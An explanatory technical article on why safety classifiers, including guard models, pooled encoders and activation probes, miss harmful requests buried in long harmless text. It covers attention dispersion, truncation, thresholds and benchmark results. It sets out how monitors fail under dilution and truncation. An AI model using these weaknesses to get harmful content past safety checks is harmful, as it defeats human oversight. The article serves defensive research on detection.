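# Why sequence classifiers miss rare signals in long inputs

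## How a classifier reaches one verdict from many tokens

A sequence classifier is a program that assigns one label to a whole text. Email services use them to catch spam, and AI companies use them to check whether chatbot requests and answers are safe. The evidence for the label is often only a small part of the text. For example, one sentence asking for help with a poisoning makes a prompt harmful, whatever surrounds it. Classifiers that reliably flag such a sentence on its own often miss it inside a long, otherwise harmless document. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers and found that detection was on average about 50 percentage points lower for inputs of 32,768 words than for inputs of 256 words.

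Three of the proposed causes come from the classifier's arithmetic: attention spread more thinly across more tokens, position signals outside the range of the training texts, and averages in which thousands of neutral tokens outweigh a few telling ones. A simpler possible cause is that developers train these classifiers almost entirely on short texts.

A harmful request of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) might appear inside 32,000 tokens of ordinary text, such as a software manual. The 40 tokens that make the input positive are the signal tokens, which test designers call the needle, and the rest are filler. The signal share is 40 out of 32,040, or about 0.12%.

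### Tokens, activations and attention

Nearly all current safety classifiers build on the transformer, the neural network design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vectors inside the network are called activations, or hidden states.

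Information moves between positions through attention. For every token the layer computes three vectors from the current activation: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The update at position $i$ is then

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(e_{im})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the attention score of token $j$, and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors; dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with vector size. The middle formula, the softmax, turns scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values. One token can gain weight only if others lose it. If all scores were equal, the 40 signal tokens would together get 0.12% of the weight. To get more, they must score higher than typical filler tokens, and this difference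 is the score gap. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

The formula doesn't depend on word order, so transformers add position encodings, which mark each token's position or its distance from other tokens.

Transformers come in two main forms, decoders and encoders. A decoder, the form behind chatbots, processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, while an encoder can use the whole text.

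### A guard model and its decision token

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label text safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta set the pattern in *Llama Guard* by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter decoder. Its input contains an instruction, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation to check and a description of the output format. The model then generates either "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and the probability of that first token is the classifier's score. Inan and colleagues trained it with a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, about an eighth of the example input.

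A decoder predicts its next token from the activation at the last position of the input. That position is the decision token, and a guard model's verdict depends on its final activation alone. From this activation the network computes a raw score, or logit $\ell$, for every word it could output next. Chen and colleagues track the margin between two of them:

$$m = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe}).$$

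A positive margin means "unsafe". If only these two words are possible, the probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

The 40 signal tokens therefore affect the verdict only to the extent that attention carries their content to the decision token at the end of the input. This can happen directly, when the decision token attends to them, or in steps, when tokens in between receive the content in one layer and pass it on in a later one. The indirect route makes it harder to explain a miss from the decision token's attention weights alone.

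A guard model does not need special training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 a fixed detection prompt and took the classification from the answer. This method gives a decision but no adjustable score.

### An encoder that pools token vectors

An encoder ends with one vector per token, $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and has to turn them into a single vector before a small final network, the classification head, can score the text. The rule for doing so is pooling. The documentation for Hugging Face's *ModernBERT*, a widely used encoder, lists two options. With "mean", the head receives the plain average

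$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i ,$$

in which each signal token of the example has a weight of 1/32,040. With "cls", the head receives only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, so that token plays much the same part as the decision token in a guard model. ModernBERT saves computation by limiting attention in some layers to a window of 128 tokens. In those layers the special token has no direct access to a distant signal.

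A classifier can also take a learned weighted average of the token vectors. The prompt classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) scores each vector with a learned vector $w$ and applies a softmax to the scores to get the weights. Each signal token can then get a weight above 1/32,040, but the weights again sum to 1 across all tokens, so any weight on filler tokens leaves less for the signal tokens.

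Companies use encoders despite their limits because encoders are fast. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 150-million-parameter encoder processed 245 conversations a second, while the 12-billion-parameter guard model Llama Guard 4 processed 1.3 on the same machine.

### A probe that pools per-token scores

A probe, which is a small classifier that takes another model's activations as input, needs even less compute. If that other model is the chatbot answering the user, the activations already exist and only the probe adds computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations $x_j$ from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They estimated that a probe needs less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model classifier, and their findings informed the probes that Google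 now runs on Gemini.

The simplest probe gives each token a score $w \cdot x_j$ and averages the scores. Another rule keeps only the highest:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j, \qquad f_{\max} = \max_{j}\; w\cdot x_j .$$

A third kind, the attention probe, takes a softmax-weighted average of the scores.

Averaging linear token scores gives the same result as scoring the average token vector, because $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w\cdot x_j = w\cdot\bar x$. A mean probe and a mean-pooled encoder with a linear head therefore do the same arithmetic on different activations, and averaging affects rare tokens the same way in both. The order does matter for the maximum, because a classifier that has already averaged its token vectors cannot recover the highest token score.

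### From a score to a flag

A classifier turns a score into a verdict by flagging the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Recall is the fraction of harmful inputs that it flags, the miss rate is the fraction of harmful inputs that it does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a small encoder caught 86% of harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.48 and all of them at 0.13. Precision, the fraction of flagged prompts that were harmful, fell from 93% to 63%. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which means the false alarm rate rose from 6% to 59%.

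The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Jeon and colleagues consider the miss rate critical because a missed harmful response does more damage than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues give a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

The AUROC, a common summary of a classifier's performance that needs no threshold, is the probability that a random positive input scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of positives at a low false alarm rate. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, a detector of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, compares several versions on English text. The original Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987 and the larger version 2 model 0.998, but at a false alarm rate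 of 1%, the original caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer model 97.5%.

Thresholds matter for long inputs because developers usually set them on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs using validation data that contained no long prompts. If added filler lowers every score, recall at the old threshold falls sharply, even though harmful inputs still score higher than harmless ones of the same length. A new threshold fixes this, but it can't help once harmful and harmless inputs have the same scores.

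### Text that never enters the classifier

Truncation is one cause of misses. Every classifier has a maximum input length, called its context window, and if software cuts off the excess, it removes any signal after the cut. Meta gives Prompt Guard 2 a window of 512 tokens and tells users to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. The example input would need at least 63 segments. If a developer instead kept only the first 512 tokens, a request placed at random would remain intact about 1.5% of the time.

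*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports truncation in a guardrail that combines a language model's activations with a small encoder limited to 256 tokens. In one task, the guardrail checked whether an answer agreed with a source passage. The passage came first, so the encoder lost both the question and the answer on every input above 1,000 tokens. But the encoder's AUROC was also near chance on short inputs, which were not truncated, and remained near chance when Ronchetti substituted an encoder with a longer window, so truncation was not what limited its performance. On a second task, harmful prompts above 1,000 tokens, truncation had little effect (AUROC 0.76 to 0.81) because the harmful content ran through the whole prompt.

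Longer windows prevent truncation for many inputs. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a version of ModernBERT with a window of 32,768 tokens, four times the original and just enough for the example. *EpiLens* (2026), a study of knowledge extraction from epidemiological papers, compares its own retrieval-based method with a classifier that gets round the limit differently. When a paper exceeds ModernBERT's normal window, the encoder processes it in several windows, and the classifier uses the average of the results. No text is lost, but the 40 relevant tokens would now be averaged twice. Truncation is also easy to check for. If changing the text beyond a certain point never changes the score, the classifier is not receiving that text.

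### Share, length and position

Once the whole input fits, adding filler still changes several things together. The signal share falls, the total length rises, and the signal's position shifts. Each bears on a different explanation. Averaging depends on share, position encodings matter where an input runs past the lengths used in training, and a classifier may have learned to expect harmful requests near the start or the end. A test that only pads a request with more and more text cannot tell these apart. Four versions of the example can, at least in part:

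| Input | Length in tokens | Signal share | Distance from signal to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Filler, then request | 32,040 | 0.12% | 0 |
| Request, then filler | 32,040 | 0.12% | 32,000 |
| Request repeated 801 times | 32,040 | 100% | 0 for the last copy |

Moving the request from the end of the filler to the start changes only its position. Replacing the filler with copies of the request restores the request's share of the input without changing the length. Chen and colleagues tested both changes. They placed harmful passages at five positions in harmless Wikipedia text, at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words, and for comparison filled the same lengths with repetitions of a harmful passage.

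The repetition test changes the number of signal tokens along with the length. That number equals share times length, so at constant share it rises with length, here from 40 to 32,040. If recall falls despite the extra signal tokens, length or something that comes with it is lowering recall. If recall holds up, the extra copies may have compensated for a weakness that would still make the classifier miss a single short request. Another way to vary the share is to compare short and long harmful passages at the same total length, though the passages then also differ in content.

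## How much safety classifiers lose as inputs grow

Chen and colleagues took the harmful and harmless passages for their benchmark from 17 public safety datasets. Some passages are user prompts, which average 8 to 182 words depending on the dataset. The others are chatbot answers, which average 60 to 272 words and appear with the user's question. For filler, the researchers cut English Wikipedia articles into chunks of at most 2,048 characters, ran several guard models on every chunk, and discarded any chunk that at least one model classified as unsafe. The filler alone should therefore not cause a guard model to flag the input.

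Each input is a passage embedded in filler text. The inputs come in eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. At each length, 2,200 inputs contain a harmful passage and 1,600 contain a harmless one. Some of the harmless passages come from datasets that test for excessive caution, so false alarms are probably more common on these inputs than on ordinary text.

The test covered 13 open guard models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, can also answer "controversial". Each appears twice in the results, once in a strict setting that counts that answer as unsafe and once in a loose setting that counts it as safe, which brings the total to 15 configurations.

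Average recall fell from 73.1% at 256 words to 23.0% at 32,768, or about seven percentage points each time the length doubled. Recall was 60.8% at 1,024 words and 43.8% at 4,096, the length of a long magazine article, so more than half of the loss had occurred by then. Guard models are small by current standards, but frontier models used as monitors also miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts of an AI agent's work.

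The false alarm rate barely changed on average, falling from 13.3% to 12.0%. Chen and colleagues write that safe recall, the fraction of harmless inputs that a model calls safe, fell by 1.3 points, but the figures in their table average out to a rise of 1.3 points, from 86.7% to 88.0%.

### Differences between models

The averages combine very different models. Six of the 15 configurations, with all figures in percent:

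| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False alarm rate, 256 words | False alarm rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 (8B) | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
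| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 43.1 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 14.8 points. WildGuard had higher recall at 256 words but caught 2 of the 2,200 harmful passages at 32,768 words. PolyGuard lost little up to 4,096 words, then almost 37 points at greater lengths.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the spread. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, ended at 7.3%, far below PolyGuard, which has 7 billion. Writing out reasoning along with the verdict doesn't guarantee high recall. The two guard models that do this, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, had recalls of 44.5% and 14.5% at 32,768 words.

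In three configurations, recall was higher at 32,768 words than at 16,384, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic. NemotronGuard V2's lowest listed recall was 17.1%, at 4,096 words, and it rose to 21.7% and then 25.1% on longer inputs.

Some of the misses happened because several models, on long inputs, produced text that the test software could not read as a verdict. Chen and colleagues counted every such output as wrong, so it became a miss if the input was harmful and a false alarm if the input was harmless. At 32,768 words, this affected 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs, 36.0% of NemotronGuard V3's, about 7% of NemotronGuard V2's and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's. These unreadable outputs explain how WildGuard can have a false alarm rate of 43.1% while catching almost no harmful inputs.

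An unreadable verdict is less dangerous than a wrong "safe", because software can detect it and hold the input for another check. Formatting failures cannot explain the overall drop in recall. Seven configurations gave a readable verdict on every 32,768-word input and still lost between 41 and 66 points.

### Lower scores or worse discrimination

Part of the loss could come from scores that drop for harmful and harmless inputs alike, and a lower threshold would correct that part. Two benchmark results suggest this. The false alarm rate fell in 11 of the 15 configurations, and ShieldGemma classified every input as safe at both 16,384 and 32,768 words.

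One version of Qwen3Guard, called Gen, allows a rough estimate, because its strict and loose settings work like a low and a high threshold:

| Setting | Recall, 256 words | False alarm rate, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False alarm rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 87.9 | 15.3 | 33.5 | 4.8 |
| Loose | 56.5 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 1.1 |

In the strict setting, recall fell by 54 points. But the false alarm rate fell too, so the model was flagging long inputs less readily than short ones. It is fairer to compare the loose setting at 256 words with the strict setting at 32,768, because their false alarm rates are similar. In that comparison, recall falls from 56.5% to 33.5%, a loss of 23 points. For this model, more than half of the measured loss looks like a general shift toward "safe", and the rest is a real loss of ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. The split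 may be different for the other models.

Two newer studies of other kinds of detector each found one of these problems almost in isolation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a detector of prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. The detector scores short overlapping windows of text and keeps the highest score. The test used slices of Hillary Clinton's emails, from 20 to 2,000 words long, with 500 clean and 500 injected documents at each length. The AUROC hardly changed, from 1.000 to 0.998, so the detector could still rank injected documents above clean ones almost perfectly. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the false alarm rate reached 100% at 2,000 words, meaning that the detector flagged every clean document.

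This failure is the opposite of what happens in most guard models, probably because a longer document has more windows, any of which can score high by chance. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same effect in detectors that check a chatbot's answer while the chatbot writes it. In a longer answer, the score has more chances to cross the threshold, which can raise both recall and false alarms. A single false alarm rate for all answers can therefore hide that the false alarms are concentrated in the long ones.

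Ronchetti found a loss that changing the classification threshold cannot fix. One part of the guardrail in that study compares a language model's activation at the last token with activations from 50 harmless and 50 harmful reference prompts. Averaged over two language models, its AUROC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554, close to chance, on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Harmful content ran throughout these prompts, so a low share of harmful text is not an obvious explanation for the drop.

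The reference prompts, however, were all short. When Ronchetti used longer reference prompts for the longer inputs, the AUROC rose to 0.722, almost the value for short prompts. So not every loss at greater length comes from filler. A classifier can also fail on long inputs that contain plenty of evidence, just because its examples were short.

### Filler compared with repetition

To separate the effect of filler from that of length, Chen and colleagues compared the filler inputs with inputs made only of repeated harmful passages. The averages cover the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting:

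| Input | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage in filler | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Harmful passage repeated | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

Classifiers lost about a third as much on the repeated passages as on the diluted ones, so length alone does not explain the misses. Chen and colleagues conclude that the falling signal share is the main cause, and attribute the remaining 17.9 points to effects of length, such as positions beyond the training range. Their attention measurements fit this conclusion, since attention to the harmful passage shrank with filler but not with repetition.

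The conclusion is plausible, but the extra copies weaken the evidence for it. With a 100-word passage, the longest input made of copies contains about 328 times as much harmful text as the longest one padded with filler, so the gap between them reflects both the removal of filler and the added harmful text. The copies also occupy every position, including the start and end, where Chen and colleagues found that models detect a single passage best.

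For the same reason, the 17.9-point loss may understate or overstate the effect of length. The extra copies may hide a larger effect, or some of the loss may come from how unusual it is for an input to contain hundreds of identical paragraphs.

Most guard models can flag an input of 32,768 words when the evidence fills it, so length does not make detection impossible. But recall fell even though the signal share stayed near 100%, so something other than a low share must also reduce recall.

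The copies also did not act as independent chances of detection. If they had, a model with only a 1% chance of catching each of 328 copies would have flagged 96% of the inputs. Actual recall was 67.5%, lower than at 256 words, where there were far fewer copies.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the filler inputs by signal share. For prompts, recall was 73.7% where the harmful passage made up at least half of the input and 31.7% where it made up less than 0.5%. For chatbot answers, the figures were 83.5% and 33.6%. This adds little to the paired test because it again compares short inputs with long ones. The passages are typically no more than a few hundred words long, so only short inputs can have a share of at least half, and inputs with a share below 0.5% are almost always long.

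### Attempts to isolate length

Another way to change length without dilution is to block attention to the filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this on general-purpose language models, using inputs that consisted of a piece of evidence, then filler, then a question. With the filler blocked, the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in a short input, but the two were farther apart. The performance of Llama 3 and Mistral still fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 blocked tokens.

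The drop in the earlier experiments, which seems to show that length does harm by itself, may come partly from the long gaps between positions that blocking the filler creates. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that blocking filler can lower accuracy more than leaving it visible. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the model could attend to neutral filler and 48% to 54% when it could not. The proposed reason is that models never encounter such gaps in training.

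The kind of padding also matters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a small Qwen model scored 59.1% without padding. With 4,096 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% when the padding was neutral text, 53.9% when the text was present but blocked, and 36.0% when it was blank space. The three padded inputs were the same length, so none of these drops can be taken as the general effect of length.

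The retrieval result shows that a language model can find a small piece of information in 32,000 tokens of neutral text with almost no errors, at least when it has a question to guide the search. Transformers therefore don't inevitably miss small signals in long filler, and an explanation of the guard models' failures has to account for why they perform so much worse.

### Harmful sentences in a list

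An older study, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), held the length constant and changed the share of harmful sentences. The researchers gave three general-purpose language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences averaged about 30 tokens and came from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and up to 30,000 for Qwen and Mistral, which have longer context windows. Harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of a list, and the researchers repeated every setting 128 times with different random sentences.

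For lists of the same length, recall rose with the share of harmful sentences. In a second experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences constant and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in all. Recall fell in all three models as the list grew.

This design avoids one weakness of the repetition test. Recall here is the fraction of harmful sentences that the model lists, so a second harmful sentence gives the model another item to find, rather than another chance to get a single verdict on the whole input right.

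However, the models also changed how readily they flagged sentences. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser presented the toxic-comment sentences one at a time, Llama 3 caught 98.4% of the toxic ones, but it flagged 37.5% of all sentences when only 10.8% were toxic, which implies a false alarm rate of about 30%. In lists, the fraction that the models flagged was much closer to the true fraction. A model that flags fewer sentences when fewer are harmful will miss a larger share of the harmful ones, even if it can still tell harmful from harmless sentences as well as before. As with Qwen3Guard, this shift may explain some of the lost recall.

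Detection also depends on how explicit the harm is. Given single sentences, Qwen 2.5 caught 86.6% of the explicitly offensive ones but only 59.1% of the implicitly offensive ones. Explicit harm was also easier to find in lists. In 1,500-token lists made up of one-quarter harmful sentences, the models generally did best when those sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral was an exception on two of the three datasets, where it did slightly better when they were in the middle.

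The signal was much less diluted in these experiments than in the guard-model benchmark. Its lowest share of the input was about 5%, while a 100-word passage makes up only 0.3% of a 32,768-word input. The lists were also random collections of sentences, so the models did not have to follow a continuous text, which may have made the task easier.

### Chat, code and Chinese text as filler

Wikipedia articles are not what most guard models process. Chen and colleagues therefore took 800 of their passages and placed each one in three other kinds of filler: real chatbot conversations, program code, and Chinese Wikipedia text. They ran six guard models on the results. The first row of the table gives the same six models on the original benchmark:

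| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 78.6 | 28.8 | 49.8 |
| Chatbot conversations | 68.7 | 27.3 | 41.3 |
| Program code | 83.7 | 49.0 | 34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7 | 38.7 | 33.0 |

Recall fell sharply with every kind of filler, so the problem is not limited to encyclopedia articles. The new rows use only about 50 harmful passages per length, so differences of a few points between them could be due to chance.

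The gap between code and conversations is larger than that. Recall was 15 points higher in code at 256 words and almost 22 points higher at 32,768. The share of signal alone cannot explain this, because code and conversations contain the same passages at the same lengths, with the same share. One possible reason is that a harmful request stands out more among lines of code than among the other requests in a conversation. But standing out does not always help, since models in the main benchmark did slightly better when the Wikipedia text was on a similar topic to the harmful passage.

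## Dispersion: why softmax attention spreads over more tokens

Softmax gives every token some weight, however low its score. One filler token gets very little, but thousands together can get most of the total and leave little for the signal. Dispersion is this spreading of weight over more tokens as the input grows.

The simplest case has one signal token and $n-1$ filler tokens with identical scores. If the signal token's score is higher by a gap $D$, the softmax gives it $e^D$ times the weight of a filler token. Its weight is therefore

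$$a = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-D}} .$$

With a gap of 8, the signal token counts as much as 2,981 filler tokens. That is plenty in a short input but not in a long one:

| Input length $n$ | Signal's weight at $D = 8$ | Gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.42 | 8.3 |
| 32,768 | 0.08 | 10.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

Setting the weight to one half gives $D = \ln(n-1)$, or about $\ln n$, which is shown in the last column. Each doubling of the length raises the required gap by 0.69, so a head whose gap is just large enough at 512 tokens needs a gap 4.2 larger at 32,768. This increase is modest compared with the 64-fold growth in length, but softmax does not widen the gap as the input gets longer, so the network must have already learned a larger gap than shorter inputs require.

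Entropy, $H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, measures the spread, and $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens that share the attention. In the example, $e^H$ rises from about 4 at 512 tokens to about 18,000 at 32,768. *DashAttention* (2026), which proposes a sparser replacement for softmax attention, describes dispersion as the ratio $H/\ln n$ approaching 1, its value when every token has the same weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failure to find the right document in a growing collection to the same effect.

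A real request has more than one token. If $k$ signal tokens all have the gap $D$, their total weight $A$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = D + \ln\frac{k}{n-k} .$$

The second term on the right depends only on the signal share. With 40 signal tokens and 32,000 filler tokens, there are 800 filler tokens per signal token. A gap of 8 then gives the request 79% of the weight, and a gap of 6.7 gives it half. Doubling both the request and the filler leaves these weights unchanged. In this simple model, dispersion comes from a falling signal share, so it cannot explain the 17.9 points of recall that guard models lost when repeated harmful passages filled the whole input.

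### The dispersion lemma and its premises

Real filler tokens have different scores, but every token's weight still has to fall eventually if the input keeps growing. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved this with a short argument. Suppose that all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and call the difference $\delta = M - m$ the spread. Let $\theta$ be the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax and equals 1 in standard attention. The numerator of any weight is at most $e^{M/\theta}$, and the denominator is a sum of $n$ terms, each at least $e^{m/\theta}$. This gives an upper bound on the weight, and swapping $m$ and $M$ gives a lower one:

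$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta} .$$

If $\delta$ and $\theta$ stay constant while $n$ goes to infinity, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, even that of the token with the highest score.

The first premise, that scores have fixed limits, holds for a broad class of transformers. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Its layers are continuous functions, and attention averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the range of the vectors it averages. Veličković and colleagues conclude that the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores has a maximum that does not depend on the input's length.

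The constant temperature is a design choice. Log-length scaling instead multiplies the scores by $\ln n$, which changes the upper bound to $n^{\delta-1}$. This bound does not shrink as the input grows if the spread is above 1. Limiting how many tokens a head can attend to also keeps the bound from shrinking. Some of ModernBERT's layers do this with 128-token windows, but those layers cannot directly access distant signals.

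The third premise, a length that goes to infinity, is the hardest to apply to guard models, because their inputs are finite. Putting $\delta$ in place of $D$ in the formula for one signal token gives the highest weight that any single token can reach. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Their figures give these limits:

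| Attention head | Spread | Highest possible weight at 32,768 tokens | Length at which the limit falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 0.9% | about 300 tokens |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 98.8% | 2.6 million tokens |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 1.0% | about 340 tokens |
| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | almost 100% | over 100 trillion tokens |

An average head cannot focus on one token among 32,768, but the lemma hardly restricts the widest heads at any length in use today, and a model may need only a few such heads to find a signal. However, these are upper limits, and a head with a wide spread can still have many tokens close to its highest score. The lemma proves that dispersion happens eventually, but it does not establish whether a given model has a problem at 32,768 tokens.

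A small weight does not always cause an error, but Veličković and colleagues prove that it does once it is too small for the computer's number format. They compare two inputs to a network with a single attention head. One contains only copies of an ordinary token, and the other also contains one distinctive token. When the distinctive token's weight falls below the format's precision, the network produces the same output for both inputs, so it must get one of them wrong. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with a relative precision of about 0.008, a head with the average spread of Gemma 2B is certain to reach this point by about 38,000 tokens.

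Deeper networks have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. These preserve the distinctive token's vector at its own position, but attention still has to carry its content to the decision token. Dispersion in one layer can also worsen dispersion in the next, because averaging makes the vectors more alike and so narrows the spread of the next layer's scores, although residual connections counteract this.

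### How low weight becomes a wrong answer

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proof of a related limit. It showed that replacing one input symbol, other than the last, changes a transformer's final activation by at most a constant divided by $n$, where $n$ is the input length and the constant depends on the network's parameters. So if the right answer depends on a single symbol, the outputs for positive and negative inputs move closer together as the input grows, and the network cannot classify either with high confidence.

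Hahn's result limits how confident a classifier can be but not how accurate it can be, because an output only slightly on the right side of the threshold still counts as correct. Hahn explains that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Hahn also studied hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token and corresponds to a temperature of zero. A hard-attention head can check whether a string of bits of any length consists only of ones. It attends to a zero if there is one, and the network then rejects the string. This is a simple case of the needle problem, so the difficulty with rare signals comes from the softmax and the scores that a network learns rather than from attention itself.

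Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, analyzed accuracy on an even simpler task. A small encoder reads a string of bits and must classify it by whether the first bit is a 1. The first bit is the signal and the rest are filler, so the encoder is a classifier for a sparse signal, although the signal's position is always the same.

Chiang and Cholak first built a network by hand that gives the first bit a score gap of $c$ and in which filler contributes exactly zero to the output. Its logit is

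$$s = \pm\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^c}{e^c+n-1},$$

with a plus sign if the first bit is 1. The sign is correct at every length, but the size shrinks. With $c = 8$, the probability that the network assigns to a positive string falls from 0.61 at 512 tokens to 0.51 at 32,768. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the two classes perfectly, while a threshold of 0.55, which works well at 512 tokens, would miss every positive string at 32,768. Dispersion can thus cause a loss of recall that a new threshold would fully repair. Later layers can also enlarge a small difference. Chiang and Cholak proved that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, can in principle restore full confidence at any length, though the version in actual software does so only partly.

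The second network is more realistic because its filler also affects the output. Each 1 contributes $+\tfrac12$ and each 0 contributes $-\tfrac12$, with the first bit's contribution multiplied by $e^c$. If all the other bits have the opposite value, they outweigh the first when $n-1$ exceeds $e^c$. The network is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if $c$ is greater than $\ln(n-1)$, the gap that gives the signal half the weight.

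This condition covers the worst case. If the filler bits are random, their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum typically reaches only about $\sqrt{n}/2$. With $c = 8$ and 32,768 bits, the first bit contributes about 16 times as much, so the network would almost never be wrong, even though that bit gets only 8% of the attention weight. How much weight a signal needs depends on whether the filler consistently pushes the verdict in one direction. Harmless text may well do so in a guard model, since it resembles the examples the model learned to classify as safe.

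Chiang and Cholak also trained small transformers on this task. Networks trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance on strings of length 1,000, and even those trained on length 300 made some errors. The shorter the training strings, the less attention weight the first bit received in the long ones. Training stops increasing the gap once it is large enough for the training lengths. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied the scores by $\ln n$, networks trained at any of these lengths reached perfect accuracy.

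### Near-competitors count more than length

The equal-filler model gives all filler tokens the same score, but a few tokens with scores close to the signal's can take more weight than thousands with much lower scores. If a signal token scores 12 above each of 32,767 filler tokens, it gets 83% of the weight. If ten of those filler tokens instead score only 1 below the signal, its weight drops to 20%, although the input is no longer than before. For a guard model, these high-scoring filler tokens might come from harmless sentences about poisons or weapons.

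A wider spread of filler scores has a similar effect, because the exponential increases the weight of high scores more than it reduces the weight of low ones. If filler scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the filler's total weight is typically about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times what it would be if every filler token had the average score. With $\sigma = 2$, this factor is 7.4. A signal token scoring 8 above the filler average then gets 1.2% of the weight at 32,768 tokens, compared with 8% in the equal-filler model.

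Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turned this into a general rule. For any set of attention scores, let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score is within $t$ of the highest, including the top token itself. They call this the gap-counting function. They then ask how large a factor $\beta$ has to multiply the scores before attention concentrates on the top token. The critical value is

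$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\; \frac{\ln N(t)}{t} .$$

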